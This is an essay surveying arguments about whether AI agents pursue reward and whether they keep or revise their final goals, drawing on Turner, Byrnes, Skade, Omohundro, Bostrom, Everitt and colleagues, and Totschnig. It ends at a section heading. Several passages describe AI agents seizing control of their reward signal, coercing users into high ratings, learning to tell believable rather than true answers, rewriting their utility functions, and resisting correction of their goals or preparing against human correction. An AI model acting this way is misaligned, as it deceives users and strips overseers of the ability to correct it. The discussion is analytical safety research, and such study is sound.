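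Turner gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the pizza shop was close or that the evening would be fun. Few people end up eating pizza because they thought about their reward circuitry, so those thoughts are strengthened little. Someone who did think that way would gradually come to care about reward for its own sake.

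Suppose a robot can put rubbish in a bin, for a reward of 1, or press the button its trainer uses to deliver reward, which would give it 10. Pressing the button every time would earn the most reward, but at the start the robot presses it only once in 10,000 tries. In a training run of 1,000 tries, it has about a 90% chance of never pressing the button. If it never does, the reward of 10 has no effect on training, and the robot only learns to put rubbish in the bin more reliably.

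This protection is fragile because, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and a standard network output, one accidental press would make another about seven times as likely, and a few more would make it a habit. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing the button would do. By then, a robot that has acquired the aim of clearing up rubbish has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of clearing up.

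Turner's view seems to conflict with textbook theorems that certain algorithms end up with the policy that has the highest return. Turner replies with the example of an addictive drug. Suppose ordinary life brings a reward of 1 at every step, and a drug on the other side of the world brings a single reward of 100 on the twentieth step of the journey. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying at home is worth 10, while the journey is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5, even with no other reward. An algorithm that works through every state and action, passing each reward back to the states that lead to it, will send the agent to the drug.

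People don't learn like this, because they can't try every action in every situation, and some actions would kill them. Most people never take the drug, so its reward never trains them to want it. They may know that it would be intensely rewarding and still avoid it.

Another argument for expecting reward-seekers is that training selects for reward and so will find an agent that wants it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a kind of search through possible policies for one that maximises expected reward. Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then an agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to touch red things all score the same. Developers can't tell from the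 training scores which of these agents they have made.

Turner therefore proposes a test to separate them. A "reward optimizer" reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner concedes that most people, unless really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Yet most would refuse the drug. If pleasure is the right stand-in for the brain's reward signal, people seem to be reward optimizers about some things and not others.

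### Planners that predict their own reward

Turner limited the essay to agents that learn without a model of the world, but people have one. They imagine what would happen if they took a job or moved house, and choose accordingly. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

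A planning agent of this kind has three parts. An actor proposes plans, a model predicts their results, and a critic scores the results. The agent carries out a plan with a high score. If the designer uses the true reward function as the critic, the agent pursues reward by construction. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks the course of action with the highest expected reward. More often, though, the critic is a value function trained to predict reward.

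In *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), Simon Skade describes a chatbot whose critic learns from people's ratings of the chatbot's answers. The critic has access to the model's predictions, including what is true and what the user believes. People give low ratings to answers they can tell are false, so the critic may at first learn to score honest answers highly.

Suppose the user is right about 95 questions in 100, and gives a reward of 1 to answers they believe and 0 to all others. A critic that predicts 1 for every true answer will mispredict the reward on the other five questions, while one that predicts 1 for every answer the user will believe will always be correct. The second critic is about as simple as the first, so further training should favour it over the first, which rewards honesty.

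The same pressure applies to every mistake people make in their ratings, because a critic that predicts the mistakes is more accurate than one that doesn't. Eventually the critic may track whatever causes the reward. A capable planner with such a critic might seize control of the reward signal or force people to give it high ratings. Skade suggests two ways to make this less likely. Developers could keep the AI from learning about reward and the people who give it, or they could stop training the critic after it has learned good values and before it learns to value reward.

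Skade's critic learns from scratch, whereas today's chatbots are first trained on human writing, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. The example shows in which direction training pushes a simplified agent, but not how far it would push a real one.

A learned value function can also keep a planner away from reward. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes this point with the drug example in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The brain's reward function would give the drug a high score, but the learned value function gives a low score to the plan of taking it, and people choose by the value function.

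Suppose someone's value function scores the plan of taking a drug at −5, because it brings to mind addiction and ruined families, while the drug itself would give an immediate reward of +10. As long as the person stays away from the drug, the score stays at −5. If they took it once and the score moved halfway to the reward, ignoring any later harm, it would rise to 2.5 and the plan would start to appeal to them. The brain's reward function is the same before and after the dose, but the person now wants something they didn't want before. An agent's values can therefore change even if its designers never change its reward function.

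Byrnes points out that some people also change their rewards to protect their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, or an opioid addict takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. We admire this in people, but the designer of an artificial agent might be alarmed to find it editing its own reward function, since the designer would then have trouble predicting what it would pursue.

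Turner and the essay's opponents can both accept the drug example. A planner pursues reward to the extent that its critic correctly predicts the reward from things it has never tried. The critic in humans often fails at this, and the failure keeps many people off heroin. A more capable machine might have a critic that predicts such rewards accurately, in which case the human example would be less reassuring.

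Chatbots raise a further problem, which Turner has since acknowledged. Children learn to love their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system, so reward strengthens other thoughts first. A language model, however, has already learned about reward from its training text when reinforcement learning begins. Training on many different tasks may then favour thoughts about reward, because the tasks have little in common except that they are graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) makes a similar argument and looks for the effect in four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model.

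### Evolution and a lifetime of learning

Two processes produce a person's values. Natural selection builds the brain's reward system, which then trains the person within one lifetime. Writers who compare people with AI disagree about which process resembles AI training, and the choice changes what the rest of the comparison means.

| In people | If AI training is like evolution | If AI training is like learning in a lifetime |
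|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | The developers, who choose the code and the reward function |
| Reproductive success | The training objective | The developers' own goal |
| The brain's reward system | Something that forms inside the trained model | The reward function |
| Learning in a lifetime | Learning by the model itself, while it works | The training algorithm |
| A person's values | The model's final goals | The model's final goals |

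Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has long compared AI training with evolution. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he argues that organisms carry out the behaviours that selection gave them and don't try to maximise their reproductive success. For example, humans evolved to like the taste of sugar and fat when both were scarce. We still like it, even though ice cream now contains more of both than anything our ancestors ate and too many calories are harmful.

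Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced people who want many other things. People invented birth control, and sweeteners that taste like sugar but don't nourish them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the link between what developers train an AI to do and what it ends up wanting will be complicated and hard to predict.

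Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this comparison uses the wrong process. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope objects that evolution only adjusts genes, once a generation, while the brain does the learning within a lifetime. If a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, it changes about 1.2 billion times for each step evolution takes. When the person dies, what the brain learned is lost, except for what was passed on through culture. In AI development, the training algorithm adjusts the AI's own network directly.

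Pope concludes from this that people today learn to like ice cream because their own brains reward them for eating it, as one would expect from that training. None of them learned what to eat on the savannah and then came across ice cream, so Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. In the usual account, by contrast, evolution trained people in one environment and they then behaved differently in another, just as an AI might behave differently after its release.

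Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose own training signal did not include what the developer wanted, let it learn billions of times more than the outer process did, and never intervene. Pope thinks no sane developer would do this.

Liking ice cream is an example of a reward system that carried over to a new environment and now rewards things its "designer" would not have chosen. The objection succeeds only against using it as an example of a learned goal that failed to carry over. Developers also write reward functions and then use them in situations they didn't foresee, so Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence about AI misalignment goes too far. However, developers can see that a reward function is bad and change it, which evolution can't do within a lifetime.

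Learning within a human lifetime is a closer match than evolution for an AI that learns by reinforcement, because in both cases reward changes the mind that will later act. The question then becomes how far people's values differ from what their brains reward, rather than how far people have strayed from reproductive success. The gap between values and reward is smaller, but it still exists in everyone who refuses a drug that their brain would reward them for taking.

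The closer match is also less reassuring than Pope suggests, because lifetime learning doesn't give everyone the same values. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a person's values depend heavily on the arguments and experiences their society supplies. They think Christian beliefs about the equality of souls played an important role in ending most slavery, and doubt that every path through history would have led to the same result. People with broadly similar brains still disagree about right and wrong, which would be a bad sign to an engineer who wanted every copy of a product to pursue the same goal.

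*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* takes the opposite view of the evolutionary record. It argues that human intelligence was a success by evolution's measure because it enormously increased the number of humans, and that no species is known to have stopped reproducing because it became too intelligent. This is a fair reply to the claim that evolution's "project" has already failed, but it doesn't show that people want what selection favoured. A population can grow for a long time because its members enjoy sex and love their children, then shrink if they find they can have sex without having children.

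### Agents that learn from experience

Pope thought it would be absurd to build an AI with evolution's two levels. Two years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed a design with a much milder form of the two levels in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems are reaching the limits of what they can learn from human data, and that the next generation should learn mainly from the results of its own actions, over months or years. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton wrote the reinforcement learning textbook with Barto.

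Their agents would learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened in the world. A report of how a cake tasted from someone who ate it is grounded, whereas an expert's rating of the recipe without baking it is a prejudgement. Silver and Sutton think relying on human prejudgement limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent can't discover a good strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

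A single grounded reward, such as profit, would make a poor guide for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that is itself a neural network and adapts to the user. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into one number. The agent learns to maximise that number, while the system uses the user's feedback to adjust the network, with the aim of increasing the user's satisfaction.

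In Silver and Sutton's proposal, as with evolution and the brain, a slow outer process sets the reward for a fast inner learner. They present it as an advantage that a little human data could support a great deal of independent learning. Unlike evolution, the outer process continues to monitor the agent, so if the agent began to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it went too far. They compare this with people who set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them, and admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

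Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but argues that the plan for controlling it would fail. An agent rewarded for its user's step count could get more reward by strapping the step tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise forever. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could get more by forcing the user to give good feedback.

Adjusting the reward doesn't help if all the available settings are bad. Byrnes imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable weights, on measures such as body mass index and company profits, and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". An agent that planned well would also expect people to correct it, and could prepare for that as it would for any other obstacle.

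Byrnes argues from examples and offers no proof that every setting would be dangerous. The examples also describe what would earn the most reward, and if Turner is right, we can't infer from that what a trained agent will try to do. Byrnes allows for this, since the drug example involves learned values that differ from reward. But such values could differ from reward in any direction, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect them to match what the designers intended.

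The obvious objection is that people learn from reward and many of them become kind. Byrnes replies that the human reward function includes social drives that Silver and Sutton's lacks. An observer with no social instincts who watches a man queue for ice cream would learn only that queueing is a way to get ice cream. Most people also feel some desire to do as others do, especially others they admire, because their brains reward fitting in for its own sake. In Byrnes's account, sociopaths lack these drives, and lessons in empathy mostly teach them to fake empathy better.

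Skade describes a possible mechanism, based on a theory that the brain's reward function can partly read a person's thoughts. In this theory, just imagining that friends would disapprove produces a negative reward, even if the person is almost sure the friends will never find out. That would explain why many people stay honest when they could get away with a lie. The chatbot in Skade's example, by contrast, gets its reward from what the user notices, so it learns to avoid only the lies that the user would catch.

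Yudkowsky and Soares also trace kindness to features of the brain that an AI would not share, but they explain it differently. They guess that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a template, and that they came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI has no toes and no similar brain to use as a template, so they doubt that its training would produce the same shortcut.

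Both accounts of kindness are conjectures about the brain, and neither applies neatly to current chatbots. Byrnes thinks a chatbot's apparent kindness is some evidence that it is really good-natured, because its first stage of training copies human behaviour directly. The warning is about agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning, which Silver and Sutton still want to build. *The Shape of the Ask* reports that Silver repeated the case for learning from experience in a *WIRED* interview in April 2026. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton has cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to develop such agents.

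Byrnes thinks some reward function probably exists that would make such an agent both highly capable and compassionate, because the human reward function sometimes produces people who are both, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

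## The view that a designed final goal would stay fixed

Learning how to give an agent exactly the intended goal would achieve little if the agent dropped that goal as soon as it could edit its own program. Several writers on AI risk think it would keep the goal, because an agent that can foresee the results of its actions can also foresee the results of changing its goal, and those results are usually bad by the standard of its present goal. They know that people change what they care about, but think people are a poor model of such an agent.

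### The argument in steps

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which predicts that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky has long used it against the idea that an AI with access to its own code would throw off whatever goal it started with. Their shared reasoning has five steps:

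1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It judges every act by how well the act serves the goal it has now, and changing its own goal is one of those acts.
3. It can predict that a later self with a different goal will pursue that different goal.
4. A later self with a different goal will usually do less for the present goal than one that still has it.
5. So the agent will usually choose not to change its goal, and will try to stop others from changing it.

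The argument applies only to final goals. An agent that wants paperclips may switch from buying steel to buying aluminium when it learns more about metals, because steel was only a means of making them. The argument also depends on the assumption, which critics dispute, that the final goal doesn't rest on beliefs the agent might give up.

This view is meant to hold whatever the goal is. Bostrom pairs it with the "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach would have as much reason to protect its goal as one that wanted to cure diseases. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine this and found that even if an agent's desires are random, instrumental rationality favours choices that preserve them.

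Bostrom thinks an agent's reason to preserve its final goal is in a sense more basic than its reason to survive. A program that can copy itself has little need to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goal continues to exist.

### The function that does the judging

Suppose an agent has the goal of making paperclips and can rewrite that goal. If it keeps the goal, it expects to make 100 paperclips. If it switches to wanting staples, it expects to make 120 staples and only 5 paperclips, from wire it has already bent. The agent judges both options by its current objective function, which counts only paperclips, so it compares 100 with 5 and keeps its goal.

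This result depends entirely on step 2. An agent could instead score each future by the function it would hold in that future, and the table shows how that changes the choice. The function in the last row gives 1,000 to every outcome.

| Choice | Paperclips | Staples | Score by the present function | Score by the function it will then hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
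| Switch to staples | 5 | 120 | 5 | 120 |
| Adopt "every outcome scores 1,000" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Keeping its goal is an agent's best choice if it judges its options by its present objective function, but its worst if it judges them by the function it would have in the future. In the second case, the best choice is to adopt a goal that any outcome would satisfy.

The numbers in the last column also have no common scale. Multiplying the staple function by 10 would not change the preferences it represents, but the switch to staples would then score 1,200, more than any other option. An agent that chose this way would be responding to an arbitrary choice of scale.

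### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. At each step $t$, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Every utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The designers always judge the agent by $u_1$, the utility function it started with.

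Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of scoring a plan:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. The hedonistic agent scores each later step by the function it will have after that step, $u_{k+1}$, while the other two use the function they have now, $u_t$. "Old" means the agent predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, however it changes itself, and "new" means it correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

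Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Its utility function is the latest reward. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command replaces the utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose an agent that plays well scores 0.5 per move on average, an agent that no longer cares about winning scores 0.05, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A steady score of $x$ per move then has a discounted total of $x / (1 - 0.9)$, or $10x$.

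| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.95 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because every move afterwards will score 1. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well either way, so it has no preference and may type the command by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.5 for its current move but only 0.45 in total for all later moves, because after typing the command it would have no reason to try, so it leaves its function unchanged.

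The theorems show that adopting the function that always returns 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent in every situation. The agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which would make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being switched off. An ignorant agent may change itself into anything at any time, since it is indifferent between the options. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it actually adopts will also choose actions that are optimal according to $u_1$.

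The proof of the last result goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would take a worse action after some observation. The model gives every observation some chance, so the worse action lowers the expected score of adopting that policy. Keeping the old policy scores higher, so the agent rejects the new one.

A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, if its behaviour stays as good by the original standard. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gave an earlier result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even when it breaks ties at random.

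Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly a tautology that a realistic agent does well by $u_1$, since $u_1$ is what it maximises. Their theorems specify exactly what goal preservation requires. The agent has to foresee what a changed self would do and judge that future by its present utility function. Intelligence might supply the foresight, but the standard of judgement is part of the agent's design. They warn that agents built to maximise the score at every step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves.

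Muehlhauser and Helm, who hold the view, accept this limit in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They exclude agents whose only goal is to maximise reward, which might hijack their own reward function, and consider an agent whose utility function assigns value to states of the world.

An agent can also keep its goal unchanged and still fail to do what its designers wanted. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of the talk that accompanied the 2008 paper, Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number directly. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out. Their chess agent could also keep its utility function and alter the chess program to report a win every time.

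A designer who wants a goal to stay fixed has to get it right the first time, because even a well-behaved realistic agent would resist attempts to correct a mistake in $u_1$. If the designer meant the agent to learn its goal gradually from people, it would prefer to stop learning and keep the goal it started with. It might also turn off any built-in exploration, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers the expected score.

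### A pill that changes what someone wants

In the *Preference stability* version of the standard human illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what it does and refuses, because he expects that he would then commit murders, and he now thinks murder is bad. It makes no difference that he would approve of the murders after taking the pill.

A pill that changes people's values and also makes them happier is a harder test. Suppose someone offers a nurse a pill that would make her stop caring about her patients, care only about collecting stamps, and feel much happier. The outcome is bad by her present values, because her patients would lose a good nurse, but excellent by the values she would have afterwards. If she refuses, she is judging by her present values, as the realistic agent does. The alcoholic who takes disulfiram to protect a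 wish to stay sober is doing much the same.

If the nurse accepts the pill, she may or may not be like the hedonistic agent. Perhaps her only final goal was always her own happiness, and nursing was a means to it. In that case, the pill serves the goal she already has and changes only a subgoal. To be an exception to the argument, she would have to care about her patients for their own sake, foresee that she would stop, and take the pill for a reason that didn't come from any of her present goals.

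Human examples can hardly refute the view, because a defender can nearly always describe some deeper goal that survived the change, as with the acquired taste for opera. The nurse's choice is also relevant to the comparison with happiness, since we should expect people to take the pill if happiness is the human objective function and to refuse it if values are.

### Why human changes of heart count for little on this view

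People take up religions, lose interest in careers and come to love things they once despised, and they seldom try to prevent these changes. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't see this as strong evidence about whether a designed agent would keep its final goal, mainly because they doubt that people have a single well-defined goal to preserve.

Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person starts in Chicago and will pay $10 for each move to a city they like better, they will go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, ending up where they started with $30 less. Omohundro relies on a result from economics that an agent can avoid all such losses only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

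Competition puts pressure on animals and businesses to avoid such losses, but only where a rival is already taking advantage of them. Evolution left many inconsistencies in human desires because nobody was exploiting them. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for every weakness that anyone might exploit and to repair it if the repair takes few enough resources. It would end up with one consistent utility function, which it would then guard.

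Bostrom, however, sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs about probabilities. A clever bookmaker could use such inconsistencies to win money from the agent, but an agent that doesn't expect to meet one, or never bets, loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of correcting them. The same seems true of inconsistent preferences. An AI might then stay somewhat inconsistent, as people do, and the contrast with human beings would be weaker than Omohundro suggests.

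Repairing circular preferences could also change the agent's goals. To break the circle of cities, the traveller has to give up one of the three preferences, and nothing in the circle determines which. Omohundro's argument implies that an agent would protect whatever goal remains after it has made its preferences consistent, which may not be the goal its designers gave it.

Bostrom explains the drift in human goals by saying that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are. We want our beliefs about our values to improve as we learn about ourselves, and from outside this can look like a change in the values. For example, someone who leaves a legal career to teach may have discovered that they never cared about law.

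Bostrom grants that people sometimes knowingly change the values themselves. A person who decides to have a child may predict that they will come to love the child for its own sake, though they don't yet particularly value the future child or even like children. He suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares about another in that way, or they may want the experience and social role of a parent, which involve coming to love the child. People whose goals conflict may also want to change some of them to reduce the conflict.

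These explanations are plausible, but they also weaken the pill example. If people are too inconsistent for their changes of heart to count as evidence against goal preservation, then Gandhi's refusal only illustrates the reasoning and can't be evidence that a machine would reason the same way.

### When an agent would change its goal on purpose

Bostrom lists four situations in which even a fully rational agent might change its final goals:

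- **Others can see its goals.** Suppose a supplier will provide enough wire for 130 paperclips, but only to an agent that cares about paying its debts for its own sake. Payment will cost the equivalent of 20 paperclips. An agent that wants only paperclips would take the wire and not pay, so the supplier refuses to deal with it and it makes 100. If it visibly adopts the new goal, it makes 110.
- **Others care what its goals are.** It might change them to please those people, or to frustrate them.
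- **It has goals about its own goals.** For example, it might want to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- **Its goals are expensive to store.** If part of the utility function takes up a lot of memory and covers situations that will almost certainly never arise, the agent may do better to delete it.

Omohundro's similar list includes an agent that wants its stored utility function to be zero for as long as possible, which it can achieve only by rewriting the function. A more practical case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets others see it. Taking revenge would leave the agent worse off, but it never has to do so if the threat works.

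Bostrom's footnotes add two further cases in which an agent's final goal might change. An agent that comes to understand the world in new terms may have to translate its old goal into those terms. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do might become altruistic towards them, because its choice would be a sign that they had become altruistic too. Bostrom points out that the second agent could get the same result without changing its goal, by acting as if it were altruistic.

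Two agents might even swap goals. A comment on a forum post by erratio gives the example of Alex, who has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music people compose, and Beth, who has a talent for composing but cares only about good paintings. If they trade final goals, Alex will paint and Beth will compose, so there will be more of what each of them originally wanted. They could instead promise to work for each other, but then each would have to trust the other to keep the promise.

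In nearly all these cases the change serves the agent's present goal, so they support step 2, but they undermine the expectation that the goal will stay the same. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover most of them, because it assumes that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself. In the model, nobody can notice the agent's new goal and treat the agent differently because of it. An AI that works among people and other AIs would often be in situations the model excludes.

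A change made for a temporary advantage may also be permanent. Once the agent's objective function includes paying its debts, the agent judges its options by that function, so it has no reason to change back when it no longer needs the supplier.

### The timing problem

A more recent objection is that an agent makes no mistake by abandoning its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent never fails to do this by abandoning a goal.

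One example is about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. In a simplified version, the job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all that day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she stops.

Southan and colleagues ask when Marian was irrational. On the first day her goal was a blue wall, and she took the means to it by painting. On the second day she did nothing towards a blue wall, but it was no longer her goal. She never seems to have had a goal and failed to take the means to it.

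They distinguish this means-rationality from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Marian may have had excellent reasons to go on wanting a blue wall. But Bostrom can't rely on such reasons, because the orthogonality thesis allows a highly intelligent agent to have any goal, however pointless. He also can't assume that changing its goal would make the agent worse off, since an AI might have no well-being.

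They claim only that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

An obvious reply is that Marian already makes a mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows it won't be unless she presses the button, so she fails to take a necessary means to her end.

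Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself of something she will need later, for instance by throwing away her brush. But they think the goal itself is an exception, because she can't fail at a goal she no longer has, as she would if she kept the goal but lost the brush.

Whether that difference matters depends on what she wanted. If she wanted the wall to be blue by the second evening, whether or not she still cared by then, losing the goal is as bad as losing the brush, since either way the wall is only half painted. If she wanted to paint the wall for as long as she felt like it, she loses nothing by dropping the goal. Many ordinary human aims are of this second kind. For example, a person who plans to have cake tomorrow and then loses the taste for it has no reason to regret not eating it.

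The paperclip agent's function counts paperclips whenever they appear, even after the agent has stopped wanting to make them, so switching to staples scores 5 and keeping the goal scores 100. Only an agent that looked no further than its next action would miss this. If two actions each made ten paperclips now, but one also turned the agent into a maker of staples, it would have no preference between them. An agent that planned even two steps ahead would normally prefer the action that kept its goal the same.

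An agent that is indifferent in the way the timing problem seems to allow is also hard to describe. Suppose Marian tries to minimise how often she wants something and fails to get it. If she is certain to finish the wall, neither keeping the goal nor dropping it brings any failures, so she has no preference. But if there is a 10% chance that the paint will run out, keeping the goal brings 0.1 expected failures and dropping it brings none. She should then drop it, along with every other goal she isn't sure to achieve, which comes close to the hedonistic agent's policy. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent is indifferent, but only because it wrongly predicts its own future.

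Southan and colleagues could fairly answer that they are describing what rationality permits, not proposing a rule for agents to follow. Part of their objection survives, because the bare requirement to take the means to whatever ends one has at the time doesn't guarantee that goals will last. Step 2 of the argument also requires the agent to judge the whole future, including the time after any change, by the goal it has now. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. An agent can promote the goal of making paperclips by increasing their expected number, but it is less clear that an agent promotes the goal of being a loyal friend by making sure it will always want to be one.

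The kind of agent that Omohundro and Bostrom describe would therefore keep its goal in most circumstances, and the timing problem gives no reason to expect otherwise. But an agent can be intelligent, or good at choosing means, without being of that kind. To build one, designers would have to give it a goal that covers the time after it might stop caring about that goal, and a way of choosing that always uses its current goal.

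## The view that an intelligent agent would revise its goals, as people do

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance. A self-driving car chooses its speed and lane, but its developers chose its goal, which is to take people safely and efficiently where they want to go. Philosophers usually expect an autonomous agent to choose its goals too, as a person does when they devote their life to knowledge or justice. Kant, for example, described autonomy as giving oneself the law.

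Wolfhart Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (*Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2020) argues that AI could be autonomous in Kant's sense, though not that anyone could build such an AI today. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have argued that an intelligent agent would preserve its goals. Totschnig calls this the "finality argument" and thinks they are wrong to treat what an agent ultimately wants as separate from what it believes about the world.

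### Two objections that Totschnig finds inconclusive

The simplest objection to the finality argument is that people change their ultimate goals, so machines could too. Someone may work for a political cause for years and then give it up to devote themselves to their family. Defenders of the argument reply that such a person's desires were too muddled to amount to a final goal. Totschnig grants that this probably explains some such changes, but not all.

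Another objection is that intelligent agents reconsider their goals, and that a person who wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would seem mad. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) observes that people often change their goals as they learn and grow wiser. He sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence, and suspects that more intelligent people may change their goals more readily. He gives no data for this, and a correlation among people would not show that intelligence caused the changes. Bostrom answers that a machine need not share our sense of which goals are absurd. It might value sticking to a goal as consistency, even when we would call that obstinacy.

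Totschnig agrees that we shouldn't assume machines would resemble people, but thinks his opponents make a similar mistake by imagining future AI as a more powerful version of present machines. A self-driving car knows only about traffic, so it can't learn anything that would make it question its goal. Most AI in 2020 was similarly narrow, but language models now learn about almost every subject. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on the article, asks whether we should be looking for the right human self-image to project onto AI at all. Totschnig thinks people are the only general intelligence we know well. With only one example, it is hard to say which human habits every intelligent agent would share.

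### What counts as a paperclip

Totschnig's own argument begins with the claim that an agent understands its goal through its picture of the world. If the agent keeps learning, that picture will change, and its understanding of the goal will probably change too.

The main example comes from the philosopher Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). An agent told to maximise the number of paperclips has to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap if anyone used them. It also has to decide whether to count objects exactly like ordinary paperclips that nobody could ever use, because the agent has turned all the paper and people into more of them.

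The same instruction to make paperclips could lead the agent to opposite plans, depending on what counts as a paperclip. Suppose it can make a trillion clips by using up everything on Earth, or a billion while leaving people and their paper alone. If anything with the right shape counts, the first plan scores higher. If a paperclip must have some chance of being used, the first plan scores nothing.

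This assumes that the agent's goal leaves the question open. Petersen allows that a designer might instead specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip within exact limits. Learning that nobody could use the clips would then make no difference to the agent, and Petersen thinks we might be in serious trouble. Totschnig argues that even this would not make the goal fixed. The metre, for example, is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, which we understand through physical theories that could turn out to be wrong.

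Totschnig is probably right that no description is perfectly fixed, but the remaining vagueness may be too small to matter. When scientists redefined the metre in 1983, for example, a factory making paperclips had no reason to change its machines. The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with such a rigid idea of a paperclip, but points out that this doesn't prove it impossible.

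### Goals that refer to nothing

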